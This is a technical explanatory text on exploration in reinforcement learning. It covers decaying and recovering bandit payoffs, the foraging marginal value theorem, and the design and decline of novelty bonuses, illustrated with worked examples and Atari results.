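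Decay adds little difficulty because it can make old evidence overstate an option's payoff but not understate it. If the agent overrates a worn-out option, it picks that option and sees the decline in the new payoffs. An option can't improve while unused, so the agent doesn't need to keep checking the ones it has set aside for improvement. It still needs to try each option enough times early on to avoid dropping a good one because of bad luck, as in any bandit problem.

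The comparison is between worst-case growth rates, and the constants differ widely. With two options, σ = 0.4, L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, FEWA's bound is about 2,270, while the lower limit for fixed payoffs is about 6. FEWA also compares up to t averages per option in round t. Both papers describe versions that need less computation, using windows of lengths such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, with somewhat weaker guarantees.

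RAW-UCB also works when payoffs fall with time instead of use, and the agent doesn't need to know which kind of decay it faces. If payoffs stay constant except for sudden drops that divide the run into S stretches, the regret grows roughly as √(SKT). When payoffs can rise as well as fall, an agent has to keep returning to poor options in case they have improved. An agent with the best possible worst-case guarantee for that setting must have regret of order √T even when no payoffs change, whereas RAW-UCB's regret in that case grows only as ln T.

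Seznec and colleagues studied restless decay using ten days of click records from Yahoo's front page in May 2009. Between six in the evening and six in the morning, readers became less and less likely to click on articles. The researchers estimated each article's click rate over those hours, without forcing it to fall at every step, and simulated an agent choosing among the articles. RAW-UCB consistently did better than FEWA and about as well as a competing method that detects sudden changes and restarts, but that method had to be given the length of the run. The best α in the experiments was 1.4, well below the 4 that the theory requires for this case.

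### When use and time both reduce payoffs

RAW-UCB handles rewards that fall with use or rewards that fall over time, but no method can keep regret below about T/8 over T rounds on every problem that mixes the two. The proof by Seznec and colleagues needs only two options, A and B, and no noise. In a run of 1,000 rounds, for example, B gives a reward of 0.5 until round 500 and then nothing. A gives a reward of 1, but the learner doesn't know whether this will last for the whole run or only for A's first 500 picks.

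During the first 500 rounds the agent can't tell which kind of A it has, because both kinds give a reward of 1 every time. Let k be the number of times it picks B in those rounds. If A lasts for the whole run, each pick of B loses 0.5, so the agent loses at least k/2. If A wears out, the best plan is to use B for the first 500 rounds and A for the last 500, which earns 250 + 500 = 750. The agent can earn at most 500 from A and k/2 from B, so it loses at least 250 − k/2.

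These two losses add up to 250 for any k, so one of them must be at least 125, one eighth of the number of rounds.

The agent can't avoid this by learning faster, because the first 500 rounds contain no evidence about A's later rewards. Information other than the rewards can help. For example, the editor of a news site may know that one article will be out of date tomorrow and another won't. If the designer can give the agent such expiry dates, or a count of what each option has left, the problem becomes one of planning.

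### Deciding when to discard an option

The guarantees for FEWA and RAW-UCB become useless when there are more options than the agent can try. A video service may have millions of items and only a few hundred chances to recommend one to a given viewer. The agent then has to decide when to discard the current option and try a new one at random.

Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, studied an endless supply of options whose starting payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each pick lowers an option's mean payoff by at most ρ. Their agent stays with one option until an upper confidence bound on its current payoff drops below 1 − δ, then discards that option permanently and draws another.

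The threshold balances two losses. An agent needs about 1/δ draws to find an option that starts above 1 − δ, and most of the options it tries on the way are much worse. Once found, a good option takes about δ/ρ picks to lose a further δ. Ignoring constants, the average loss per round is therefore

δ + ρ/δ²

where the first term comes from accepting options below 1 and the second from searching for replacements. The two terms are equal when δ = ρ^(1/3). If ρ = 0.001, the agent should aim for options above about 0.9. It will need around ten draws to find one, and can use it for about 100 picks before it has lost another 0.1.

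With this threshold, the agent's regret grows roughly as ρ^(1/3)T or √T, whichever is larger. Kim and colleagues proved that no method's regret can grow more slowly in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. When payoffs are fixed, the rate is √T. Over 10,000 rounds with ρ = 0.001, ρ^(1/3)T is 1,000 and √T is 100, so decay makes this version of the problem harder. Because the supply of options is endless, an unused option with a payoff close to 1 always exists, and the agent keeps losing payoff while it searches for one. In a small set, the best available payoff falls as the agent uses the options, which also lowers the standard against which the agent is judged.

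The threshold depends on ρ, which a designer may not know. Kim and colleagues gave a version that estimates ρ, but its regret bound is never below order T^(3/4). *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2024) allows an option to lose much of its value in one step. It combines the discard threshold with a choice of windows like that in RAW-UCB. The agent computes an upper bound from the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on payoffs, and discards the option if any of these bounds is below the threshold. To set the threshold well, the designer still needs to know roughly how much decay to expect over the whole run and how rare good options are.

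### Payoffs that recover with rest

An agent that permanently discards options whose payoff has fallen will make a mistake if rest restores them. For example, a listener who is sick of a song may enjoy it again next month. When payoffs recover, always choosing the option with the highest current payoff is also no longer the best plan, because using an option now reduces its later payoff.

Suppose action A has a payoff of 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 after 0, 1, 2 or 3 rounds of rest, and its payoff stays at 2 after longer rests. Action B always has a payoff of 0.4. An agent that takes A as soon as its payoff exceeds B's alternates between the two and averages (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 per round. Resting A for two rounds between uses raises the average to 0.6. Resting it for three gives three payoffs of 0.4 and one of 2, for an average of 0.8. A fourth round of rest lowers the average to 0.72 because A's payoff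 no longer increases.

The agent that alternates may never learn this, because it always takes A after one round of rest and so never sees A's payoff after three. Random exploration corrects the mistake slowly, because the agent has to pick the worse-looking option twice in a row to let A rest for three rounds. With ε fixed at 0.1, that happens about once in 850 rounds. The agent must also record how long A had rested when it sees the payoff of 2, because an agent that keeps only a single average for A will treat that payoff as random variation.

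Immorlica and Kleinberg use the name *recharging bandits* for problems in which an option's payoff grows with the time since its last use. According to *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023), they found an efficient way to plan a schedule as close to the best one as desired, provided that each extra round of rest adds no more to the payoff than the one before. The example doesn't meet this condition, because A gains 0.5 from its second round of rest and 1 from its third. In a related problem, the blocking bandit, an option has a fixed mean payoff but becomes unavailable for a known number of rounds after each use.

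In these models, only the time since the last use matters. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021), the effect of repeated use builds up. Each option has a satiation level s, which starts at 0. After each round, the level becomes φ(s + 1) if the agent used the option and φs if it did not, where φ is between 0 and 1. The option's payoff is b − λs, where b is the payoff when s is 0 and λ is how strongly satiation reduces it. The full model also adds random noise to s.

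With b = 1, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, repeated use gives payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which approach 0.5. After a long run of use, one round of rest brings the payoff back to 0.75 and a second brings it to 0.875. Both the decline and the recovery slow over time.

Taking the highest payoff each round can fail to maximize the total, even over three rounds. Suppose option 1 yields 1 when fresh and option 2 yields 1.75, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 for both. An agent that always takes the highest payoff uses option 2 twice, for 1.75 and 1.25. In the third round both options yield 1, so its total is 4. If it uses option 1 in the second round instead, option 2 recovers to 1.5 by the third, and the total is 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25.

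Leqi and colleagues proved that always taking the highest payoff is optimal when all options have the same b, λ and φ and there is no noise. The agent then cycles through the options. For options that differ, they proposed planning w rounds at a time. With w = 1, this is the same as taking the highest payoff, and with w = T it gives the best plan for the whole run, but computation rises steeply with w. They showed that planning about √T rounds at a time loses at most an amount proportional to √T compared with the best plan.

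A learner has to estimate b, λ and φ. Leqi and colleagues' method first uses each option many times in a row to measure how fast its payoff falls, then estimates the three numbers and plans with them. This repetition lowers the agent's early rewards, but an agent that switched at the first sign of decline would have little data on the rates it needs for planning.

*Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) presents a more general model for messages that encourage people to exercise. Each type of message has a hidden state that changes by a known rule, depending on whether the system sends that message. The expected response depends on this state and on some unknown constants. In each round, the algorithm estimates the constants and starting states from past responses, then chooses the message with the highest upper confidence bound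 on its current expected response.

Under certain conditions, this algorithm's regret grows only as the logarithm of time, while the regret of algorithms that ignore habituation can grow in proportion to time. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) shows in a proof that the expected loss in a round is at most the width of the chosen option's confidence interval, plus a term for the chance that an interval misses the true value. The loss therefore falls as the estimates improve, which leads to guarantees such as logarithmic regret.

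Mintz and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated people, whose characteristics they estimated from a clinical trial of physical activity and weight loss. It produced about 1,000 more steps per day than the other algorithms. The simulation used the same kind of habituation model that the algorithm assumes, so the gain might be smaller in real people. An agent that chooses by current effect also doesn't plan when to rest an action. In the example with A and B, it would still take A after one round and average 0.45 even if it knew every payoff.

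### Leaving a patch before it is empty

In the problems so far, switching takes no time. But an animal that leaves one berry patch for another spends time travelling without eating. In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov showed that a forager should leave a patch when its rate of food gain there falls to its average rate over the whole habitat, including travel time. This result is called the marginal value theorem.

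For identical patches, let g(n) be the total food from n units of time in a patch and x the travel time between patches. The forager wants to maximise g(n)/(n + x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

g′(n) = g(n)/(n + x)

The left side is the current rate of gain and the right side is the long-run average.

For example, a patch might yield 10 berries in the first round, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, with the next fresh patch two rounds away. Leaving after one round gives 10 berries every three rounds, or 3.3 per round. Leaving after two, three or four rounds gives 4.5, 4.8 and 4.7 berries per round, respectively. The forager should therefore leave after three rounds, when the next picking would yield 4 berries, less than the average of 4.8. If travel took six rounds, the forager should stay for four. A forager that ignored travel would compare the 8 berries here with the 10 in a fresh patch and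 leave after one round.

The theorem assumes that the forager knows the average rate, but a learning agent has to discover it. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural-network agents learn to leave at the right time. They adapted a game in which an agent moves around a two-dimensional map with two patches. After n steps in a patch, the agent receives a reward of 30e^(−0.01n) per step, and the patch darkens as the reward falls. The patches are 3, 5, 7 or 9 steps apart, depending on the map. According to the theorem, the optimal stay is about 24 steps when the patches are 3 steps apart and about 40 when they are 9 steps apart.

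The researchers compared three learning methods. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after a series of actions. It uses these predictions to train its policy. PPO and R2D2 learn from experience without such a model. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps. The researchers then ran the best policy from training 25 times on each map, with 1,500 steps per run.

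R2D2 showed no sign of learning and was left out of the tests. DreamerV2 scored higher than PPO on every map and took more direct routes between patches. It stayed in patches for close to the optimal time given by the theorem, although it tended to stay too long on at least three of the four maps. PPO stayed much too long on all four, and its average stay was longest on the map where it should have been shortest.

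Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, and not reward maximisation alone, leads agents to leave patches efficiently. The result is consistent with that, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the world model, because the three methods differ in many other ways. The researchers didn't tune any of the methods and trained each only three times. They also set PPO's entropy coefficient to zero, which removed the term that could have kept its policy from narrowing early. A tuned PPO agent might do considerably better. The researchers tested the agents on the same four maps used in training, so the results don't show whether DreamerV2 could work out when to leave at a new distance.

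DreamerV2's tendency to overstay has several possible causes. Fonseca and colleagues point out that the agent sees only part of the map and chooses its actions partly at random. Discounting explains little, since DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995 would lengthen the best stay by about one step at most. The shape of the reward may matter more, because on the map with the shortest distance, staying ten steps too long lowers the average reward by only 1.4%, while leaving ten steps too early lowers it by 2.8%. An agent whose leaving times vary therefore does better to err toward longer stays, and training only weakly discourages a small overstay.

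## Setting the size and decline of a novelty bonus

In the foraging game, an agent receives some reward at every step in a patch, so it can learn from its first moves. In many other tasks, it gets no reward until it has completed a long sequence of correct actions. Until then, its value estimates stay at zero and it has nothing to exploit. A novelty bonus gives it something to pursue in the meantime. The designer must choose the bonus's initial size and how fast it falls. A bad choice can leave the agent stuck with a poor policy or distract it from the task.

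### Why random actions fail on long tasks

Suppose a corridor has 20 rooms, each with one door to the next room and one back to the start. The only reward lies beyond the last room. An agent that picks doors at random has to choose correctly 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average, and each extra room doubles that number. Changing ε makes no difference, because the agent can't rank the doors until it has found a reward.

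An agent that always heads for the nearest door it has never tried reaches the reward within 230 steps. A novelty bonus produces similar behaviour through the value estimates. The training system adds the bonus to the reward r in the correction for V(s), so an unfamiliar door in room 10 raises the estimate for room 10, then for room 9, and so on back to the start. With γ = 0.95, a bonus of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.60 at the start. As the agent uses the doors near the start, their bonuses shrink, and the bonuses further along eventually outweigh them.

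UCB1 adds its margin only when the agent compares the actions currently available. In the corridor, that margin would make the agent try both doors of each room it entered, but would give the agent no reason to travel to a distant room.

### Matching the bonus to the error in an average

The most common formula for the bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that situation and β sets the bonus's size. The square root comes from the error in an average of n rewards. If a single reward has variance σ², the sum of n independent rewards has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√n, and halving it takes four times as many tries.

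For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on bad luck. The chance that the average of n rewards falls more than x below the true mean is at most e^(−2nx²). If x is β/√n, this limit becomes

e^(−2β²)

and n has cancelled out. A bonus of β/√n therefore protects a good action against bad luck equally well after four tries and after four thousand. With β = 1, the chance that the average plus the bonus still underrates the action is at most 13.5% at any given n. With β = 2, it is at most 0.03%.

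Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, used this bonus in tasks with many steps. Their agent records the average reward R̂ for each action in each situation, and T̂, the share of times the action led to each next situation. It then finds the value Q of every action by solving

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

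where the sum runs over all next situations s′ and the maximum over all actions a′ available there. In every situation the agent takes the action with the highest Q. Because the bonus is inside the equation, the value of each action includes the bonuses the agent can expect to collect later. Actions that the agent has never tried start with the highest value any action could have, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards are at most 1.

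The proof that this works relies on optimism. If the bonus is always at least as large as the estimation error, the agent never underrates an action. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent acting on an optimistic model collects the reward if the model is right and learns something useful if it is wrong. Such an agent can make only a limited number of mistakes, because its estimate for each action becomes accurate after a limited number of tries.

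Strehl and Littman proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible value at all but a limited number of steps. (Here ε is a tolerance, not an exploration rate.) With S situations and A actions, and ignoring logarithms, the limit grows as

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

This is polynomial in the quantities that describe the problem, whereas the number of steps random exploration takes in the corridor grows exponentially with the corridor's length. The guarantee doesn't specify when the mistakes occur, so an agent may behave well for a long time and then start making mistakes again when it enters a new part of the environment.

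The numbers in the guarantee are far too large to use directly. For 100 situations, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4 × 10¹³ steps before any constants. The proof also sets

β = (1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2)

where m is the number of tries of each action that the agent uses for its estimates, after which it ignores further data. The logarithm is there because the bonus has to be large enough at every count of every action, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) is there because an error about where an action leads can affect all later rewards. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 31. An action that the agent has already tried 10,000 times would still earn a bonus of 0.31, when the largest possible reward is 1.

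Designers therefore tune β and take only the bonus's rate of decline from the theory. Strehl and Littman found that the agent does better in practice when m is very large or infinite, although their proof needs a limit on m.

### When the bonus falls too fast

Suppose a good action has averaged a reward of 0.1 over 4 unlucky tries, while its rival has averaged 0.5. Both get a bonus with β = 1, and the agent picks the action with the higher sum of average reward and bonus.

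With a bonus of 1/√n, the good action's score is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The rival's score is 0.5 + 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried it. The agent returns to the good action once N exceeds 100, because the rival's score then drops below 0.6. With a bonus of 1/n, the good action's score is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, and the agent never returns to it because the rival's score stays above 0.5.

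Even with the slower rate, the agent can abandon the good action if β is too small. If that action's average is still 0.1 after 7 tries, its score with the 1/√n bonus is 0.478, and the agent never tries it again. UCB1 would eventually return to it because the ln t term in its bonus raises a neglected action's score, but β/√n has no such term. β therefore has to be large enough from the start that a run of bad luck is unlikely to make the agent abandon the good action, which is why the formula for β includes δ.

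If a bonus falls faster than 1/√n, no β is large enough for every problem. Kolter and Ng (2009) proved this in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* for any bonus that never exceeds β/nᵖ, where β is constant and p is greater than 1/2. For every such bonus, there is a problem on which the agent has a more than 15% chance of falling short of the optimal value by more than a fixed amount at an unlimited number of steps. So no polynomial can limit the number of its mistakes with high probability. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that a fast-falling bonus fails on most problems.

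The proof uses a bandit with two options. One pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. The other gives a slightly lower fixed payoff, which the agent knows, so it earns no bonus. Take a bonus of β/n with β = 1, and a fixed payoff of 0.7. If the uncertain option pays at most 14 times in its first 22 tries, which happens with probability 16%, its average payoff plus bonus is at most 15/22, or about 0.68. The agent then switches to the fixed payoff and never goes back, losing an average of 0.05 per round. A larger β protects the agent in this case, but the random error in the average shrinks only as 1/√n, so at some larger n it will exceed the bonus again. For a larger β, the proof therefore uses a fixed payoff closer to 3/4. The permanent loss is about 0.047/β per round, so increasing β reduces the loss but doesn't rule it out.

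Kolter and Ng nevertheless recommended a bonus of β/(1 + n) and showed what it gains. Their agent is Bayesian: it starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates this with experience. The count n includes imaginary observations that represent its initial beliefs. The researchers compared it with the best plan for an agent with those beliefs, which may itself stop exploring before it finds the best action, as in the earlier case of incomplete learning. With β = 2H², where H is the number of future steps that count, the agent comes within ε of that plan at all but about

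SAH⁶/ε²

steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding limit for methods that aim at the truly optimal policy is S²AH⁶/ε³. With 100 situations and ε = 0.1, the new limit is 1,000 times lower. The two limits aren't directly comparable, since matching the best plan under the agent's beliefs is an easier goal than finding the best policy.

Kolter and Ng also ran both bonuses on a small test problem with five situations and two actions, in which 20% of the time the agent takes the action it didn't choose. Averaged over 500 trials, the faster-falling bonus earned more reward than Strehl and Littman's, and settling on a poor policy was not a major problem. The best β was 2.5 for each bonus, while the theory behind the 1/n bonus required 72. Kolter and Ng stress that the test is too small to be a rigorous evaluation. They also found that strong but wrong initial beliefs hurt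 the agent, because these beliefs count as imaginary observations, which shrink the bonus before the agent has made any real ones.

*Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) describes a later Bayesian method that makes the agent more optimistic about where its actions lead instead of adding a reward. The method has a tighter bound than Kolter and Ng's and seemed less sensitive to tuning in the experiments.

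A designer can choose between the rates by considering how much reward a permanent mistake would lose. In a short run, or one in which several actions are almost equally good, 1/n wastes fewer steps. If the agent will act for a long time and one action may be much better than it first appears, 1/√n is safer. With β = 1, a bonus of 1/n falls to 0.01 after 100 tries, while a bonus of 1/√n takes 10,000. Over 10,000 tries, an action's bonuses add up to about 10 with 1/n and about 200 with 1/√n.

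### When the bonus stays too large

A bonus changes the problem that the agent is solving. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the total reward as

r = rᵉ + ηrⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward and η is a scaling factor. They point out that if the intrinsic part persists, the policy that maximises the total may differ from the one that is best for the task.

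For example, suppose action A gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0.4, and the agent has already tried A often enough that its bonus is negligible. With a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action has been tried, the agent tries B about 100 times before B's bonus drops below 0.1, and gives up about 10 units of reward in total. If B's bonus stays at 0.2, the agent prefers B forever and loses 0.1 in every round. A bonus based on prediction error can persist like this if the environment contains unpredictable noise.

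Small remaining bonuses can matter in long tasks because value estimates add them up over future steps. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 at every step has a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals the largest single reward if rewards are at most 1. An agent may then prefer wandering through slightly unfamiliar rooms to collecting a reward that ends the episode. The designer should therefore compare the task reward with the discounted sum of bonuses along a path, since the bonus at a single step can look negligible.

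One remedy is to lower η over time. But if η falls with the total number of steps, the agent explores too little in places it reaches late. An exploration rate that falls with the total number of rounds has the same problem.

### Counting situations that almost never repeat

The formulas so far need a count n, which is useless if the agent almost never sees exactly the same situation twice. In the Atari experiments below, the researchers shrank each screen to 42 × 42 pixels with eight shades of grey, which still leaves 8¹⁷⁶⁴ possible images. Nearly every screen has a count of zero and would therefore get the same bonus.

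Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they calculated from a density model. This is a program that learns from the screens seen so far and assigns a probability to any screen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model trains on it once. If the model were simply counting, with the screen appearing N̂ times among n̂ observations, these would be

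ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 0.01. If one round of training on that screen raises this to 0.012, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 5 and a bonus of 1/√N̂ is 0.45. If training raises it only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99 and the bonus is 0.10. The bonus falls because each further round of training on a familiar screen changes its probability less. The model also generalizes across similar screens, so a new screen that resembles many old ones already has a high pseudo-count.

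Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They had the agent alternate between waiting and moving up, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, so a designer can't take β from the theory of exact counts and expect the same amount of exploration.

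Hashing is a simpler approach. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method maps each state to a hash code and counts the codes in a table. The bonus is

β/√n(h(s))

where h(s) is the code for state s. One way to compute the code is to multiply a list of the state's features by a fixed random matrix and keep only the signs of the results. With 16 signs there are 65,536 possible codes. The bonus falls whenever the agent meets any state with the same code. If the code is too short, the count for a new room may already be high because a familiar room has the same code. If it is too long, almost every state has its own code and the original problem returns.

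An elliptical bonus avoids dividing states into separate boxes. It describes each situation and action by a list of numbers, the feature vector φ, and keeps a matrix Λ that starts as λ times the identity matrix, where λ is a small positive number. After every step, the training system adds φφᵀ to Λ. The bonus is

β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Suppose there are two features, λ and β are both 1, and the agent has made 99 visits with φ = (1, 0). The bonus for another such visit is 1/√100 = 0.1. For φ = (0, 1), a new direction, the bonus is 1. For φ = (0.8, 0.6), which is partly familiar, it is 0.61. If every situation has its own feature, the formula reduces to β/√(n + λ), so it generalises the count-based bonus.

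The bonus falls as the agent gathers data along the same directions in feature space. Theorists often use it because it measures the error of a linear prediction, just as 1/√n measures the error of an average. But it depends on the features, so if two rooms have the same feature vector, visits to one also lower the bonus for the other, even if only one contains the reward.

### Using prediction error instead of a count

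A training system can also judge familiarity by how well a neural network predicts what the agent will see. Caron and colleagues give the basic form as

(η/2) ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

where f(s, a) is the network's prediction of the next situation, s′ is what the agent actually saw, and the bars measure the distance between them. The network trains on the agent's experience, so the bonus falls as its predictions improve.

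Predicting every pixel makes the bonus depend on details that don't matter, such as moving leaves. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues replaced the raw situation with learned features φ(s), which gives the bonus

(η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the network's prediction of the next features from the current features and the action. They trained φ on a separate task: working out which action the agent took from the situations before and after it. This encourages the features to represent things that the agent's actions affect and to leave out the rest.

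Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't predict the future at all. It uses a target network g with random weights that never change, and trains a second network ĝ to reproduce g's output on the situations that the agent visits. The bonus is

‖ĝ(s′) − g(s′)‖²

The output of g is meaningless, but ĝ can match it only in situations similar to those in its training data, so the error is high in new situations and falls as ĝ trains on them. This method needs no density model or count. Because g is deterministic, random outcomes in the environment don't make its output harder to predict.

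None of these prediction errors has to fall as 1/√n. In the simplest case, each visit trains the network on one fixed target and removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the squared error drops by 19% per visit. The table compares this decline with the two count-based rates when every bonus starts at 1.

| Visit | 1/√n | 1/n | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
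| 25 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | less than a billionth |

The prediction error starts by falling more slowly than 1/n but soon drops far below it. Such a bonus stays under β/n for some β, so Kolter and Ng's theorem applies to it. In real networks, though, the error can stall, or, because the network generalises, it can fall in places the agent has never visited. Burda and colleagues also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of bonuses varies, which keeps its scale up as the raw errors shrink. A designer who uses a prediction error therefore has to measure the rate of decline rather than read it from the formula. One way is to save a set of situations, retrain the network on some of them a known number of times, and plot the bonus against that number.

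### What the early Atari results showed

Bellemare and colleagues selected five Atari games that ε-greedy exploration handles badly. The hardest was Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get through rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Most published agents had an average score close to zero. The researchers added the bonus

0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus also led to quick progress in Venture, another game with rare rewards.

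Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced the simple density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the previous ones. The new agent reached a higher maximum score than the old one in 52 of 57 games. The gains from either bonus were largest in games with rare rewards. The researchers expected a bonus to help little in easier games such as Asteroids and Berzerk, and warned that it could do harm by distorting the rewards.

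The speed at which the bonus reaches earlier choices also matters. The standard correction moves information back one step at a time, so a bonus at the end of the 20-room corridor may need many visits to affect the first choice, and it shrinks with every visit. Both teams mixed this correction with one based on the total reward the agent actually received over the rest of the episode, which reaches every earlier step at once. Ostrovski and colleagues found that this mixture greatly helped exploration in the games with the rarest rewards. Bellemare and colleagues had found that it improved results even without a bonus, so their scores can't be attributed to the bonus alone.

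PixelCNN also shows how a practical adjustment can change the rate of decline. Pseudo-counts should grow in step with real counts, which requires the density model to learn more slowly over time. A neural network trains badly under that condition, so Ostrovski and colleagues kept its learning rate constant and shrank its measured surprise instead:

N̂ = 1/(exp(c n^(−1/2) G) − 1)

Here G is ln ρ′ − ln ρ, with negative values set to zero; c is a constant of about 0.1; and n is the number of times the model has trained on any screen. For an equally surprising screen, the bonus 1/√N̂ falls roughly as n^(−1/4). The bonus for a room that the agent first enters after 100 million updates is therefore about a tenth of what it would have been after 10,000. This schedule still gave the best results in the hard games.

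These scores are now of historical interest. In 2018, random network distillation averaged about 8,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without a density model. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It combined random network distillation, kept as a lifelong bonus, with an episodic bonus so that the novelty bonus would not run out before the agent had solved the task.

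### When the bonus should reach zero

A count-based bonus falls with every visit, whether or not the agent learns anything. Caron and colleagues argue that the bonus should reach zero when the agent has nothing left to learn about how the environment works. Their bonus is information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the environment. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this bonus tends to zero as data accumulate, and that the value of each policy then tends to its value under the task reward alone. The bonus's influence on the agent therefore fades without a schedule for η.

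Information gain may fall too fast, though. For an action with an unknown success rate, the expected gain from one more try is roughly 1/(2n) after n tries. Bellemare and colleagues proved that information gain in their density models is at most 1/N̂. From this and Kolter and Ng's theorem, they concluded that an agent whose bonus is proportional to information gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, so they chose 1/√N̂ instead.

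Both arguments can be right, because Caron and colleagues proved what limit the bonus approaches if the agent gathers enough data, while Kolter and Ng showed that an agent may stop gathering data. In the comparison of 1/√n with 1/n, the abandoned action keeps its bonus of 0.25 forever. The agent never collects that bonus, so the bonuses it does collect tend to zero, just as they would if it had learned everything. To check whether exploration is complete, a designer should therefore compute the bonus for neglected actions as well as for those the agent takes.

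The speed at which information gain can reach zero depends on the environment. For situations and actions described by continuous numbers, and a standard kind of statistical model called a Gaussian process, Caron and colleagues give a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions and α measures how smoothly the environment responds to changes. With α = 2 and two dimensions, reducing the bonus to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as much data. With eight dimensions, it takes about a million times as much. The rate assumes that the data come from passive or random sampling, and an agent that chooses what to observe may do better.

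Calculating information gain exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so Caron and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next situation. The bonus is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one of two networks gives a probability of 1 to a door leading to a kitchen and the other gives a probability of 1 to it leading to a hall, the bonus is ln 2, or 0.69. If their predictions are the same, the bonus is zero, even if both give the kitchen and the hall equal probability. In their experiments, an agent that planned ahead with this bonus did substantially better than the alternatives in environments with rare rewards. But the networks can also make the same wrong prediction, and then the bonus reaches zero before the agent has learned what is behind the door.

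## Preventing the novelty bonus from running out too early

A novelty bonus can run out before the agent reaches any task reward, even if its size and rate of decline are sensible. The agent can use up the bonus along the route to an unexplored place, turn aside before it gets there, and later have no bonus left to draw it back.

### How an agent loses a half-explored corridor

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, called this failure detachment and illustrated it with a maze on each side of the agent's starting point. Suppose instead that the agent starts between two corridors, one running west and one running east. Each is like the earlier 20-room corridor, where a wrong door leads back to the start. The only task reward is at the far end of the west corridor. The bonus in each room starts at 1 and falls as quickly as the squared prediction error in the earlier table.

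1. The agent happens to go west first. Each new room pays a bonus, and the agent learns the way to room 10.
2. A random action sends it east. The rooms there still pay the full bonus, so it learns to go east and works through all 20 of them.
3. The bonus in the east runs out. If the agent has visited the first ten west rooms 100 times each, their bonus is now practically zero. Room 11 would still pay 1, but no room on the way to it pays anything.
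4. With no bonus to follow, the agent picks doors at random. It needs 11 correct choices in a row to reach room 11, which happens on one attempt in 2,048.

The agent once learned the way to room 10. Strehl and Littman's agent would retain that route because it stores a separate value for every door, and the untried door out of room 10 would keep the highest possible value until the agent used it. A neural network uses the same weights for all rooms, so training on the east corridor can overwrite what it learned about the west, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Detachment requires losing both the bonus and the route, so a designer can prevent it by preserving either one.

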